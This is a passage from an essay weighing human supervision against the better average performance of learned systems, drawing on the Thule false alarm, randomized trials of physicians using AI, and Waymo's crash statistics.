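A plain "no match" therefore has one advantage over a doubtful answer with a warning attached. A busy user can approve the doubtful answer with a click, but after a "no match" the user has to do the work or leave the case undone. But the user also loses the system's best guess, which in this example was right 80 times out of 100.

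### Human judgement as the safeguard

The 1980s critics who wanted people to supervise military computers could cite the false alarm at Thule. The warning was a silent error, but an air marshal checked it anyway.

The medical experiments suggest that people can't be relied on to do this every time. They also suggest why the Thule alarm was handled well. Almost anybody would want to check an unexpected report of a nuclear attack, whereas a rating one step too high on a familiar scale gives a radiologist no particular reason to doubt it. The air marshal also had enough time. If human supervision is limited by attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, it will be weakest when many decisions arrive at once, as is likely in a war.

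Adding a person does not always improve on the machine, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials of physicians working with AI. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. In the other two, physicians did better with AI than without it, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three trials. Explanations were one of MYCIN's main safeguards, but *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

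These trials show that people are poor at catching occasional errors in routine work, but they do not directly test the critics' claim that people can cope with events nobody had anticipated. The experiments mostly used ordinary medical cases, for which the AI gave a plausible but wrong answer. In a strange case, a learned system's output may be absurd enough for anyone to notice, or a person may know something that the system was never given.

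The critics' case for human supervision therefore holds only under stricter conditions than they stated. A person needs time, evidence besides the machine's answer, and few enough alarms to take each one seriously. An officer who sees only the computer's conclusion, eight minutes before impact, has none of the advantages the air marshal had in 1960.

### The case for better averages

Defenders of learned systems can reply that what matters is how many people get hurt, and that a system with fewer failures may save more lives even if its failures are unpredictable. Driving is the best example. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver and had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also reported 95 percent fewer crashes with serious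 injuries or deaths.

Those are the company's own figures, but outside evidence is consistent with them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of insurance claims that also found substantial reductions.

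This reply is strong for driving. A car about to hit something usually has no time to hand control to anyone, so the number of failures matters more than whether they are visible. A rule that kept driverless cars off the road until they could detect all their own mistakes would probably have caused hundreds more injuries. Crash statistics leave out some harm, such as the 40-minute delay to the ambulance, but such harm would have to be very common to cancel out 841 crashes.

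The reply depends on having a reliable average. A car crash is hard to miss, even if the car gave no warning, and Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for their crash rate to be meaningful. Silent errors in medicine are harder to count, because a patient may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. A system that warns of nuclear attack has no meaningful average for its performance in a real attack, since none has occurred.

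An average can also look good for years because the failure that matters most has not happened yet. Suppose a learned system prevents 1,000 units of ordinary harm every year but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a silent error that causes a million units. The expected net gain is zero, but there is a 99 percent chance that the first ten years of records will show only the benefit.
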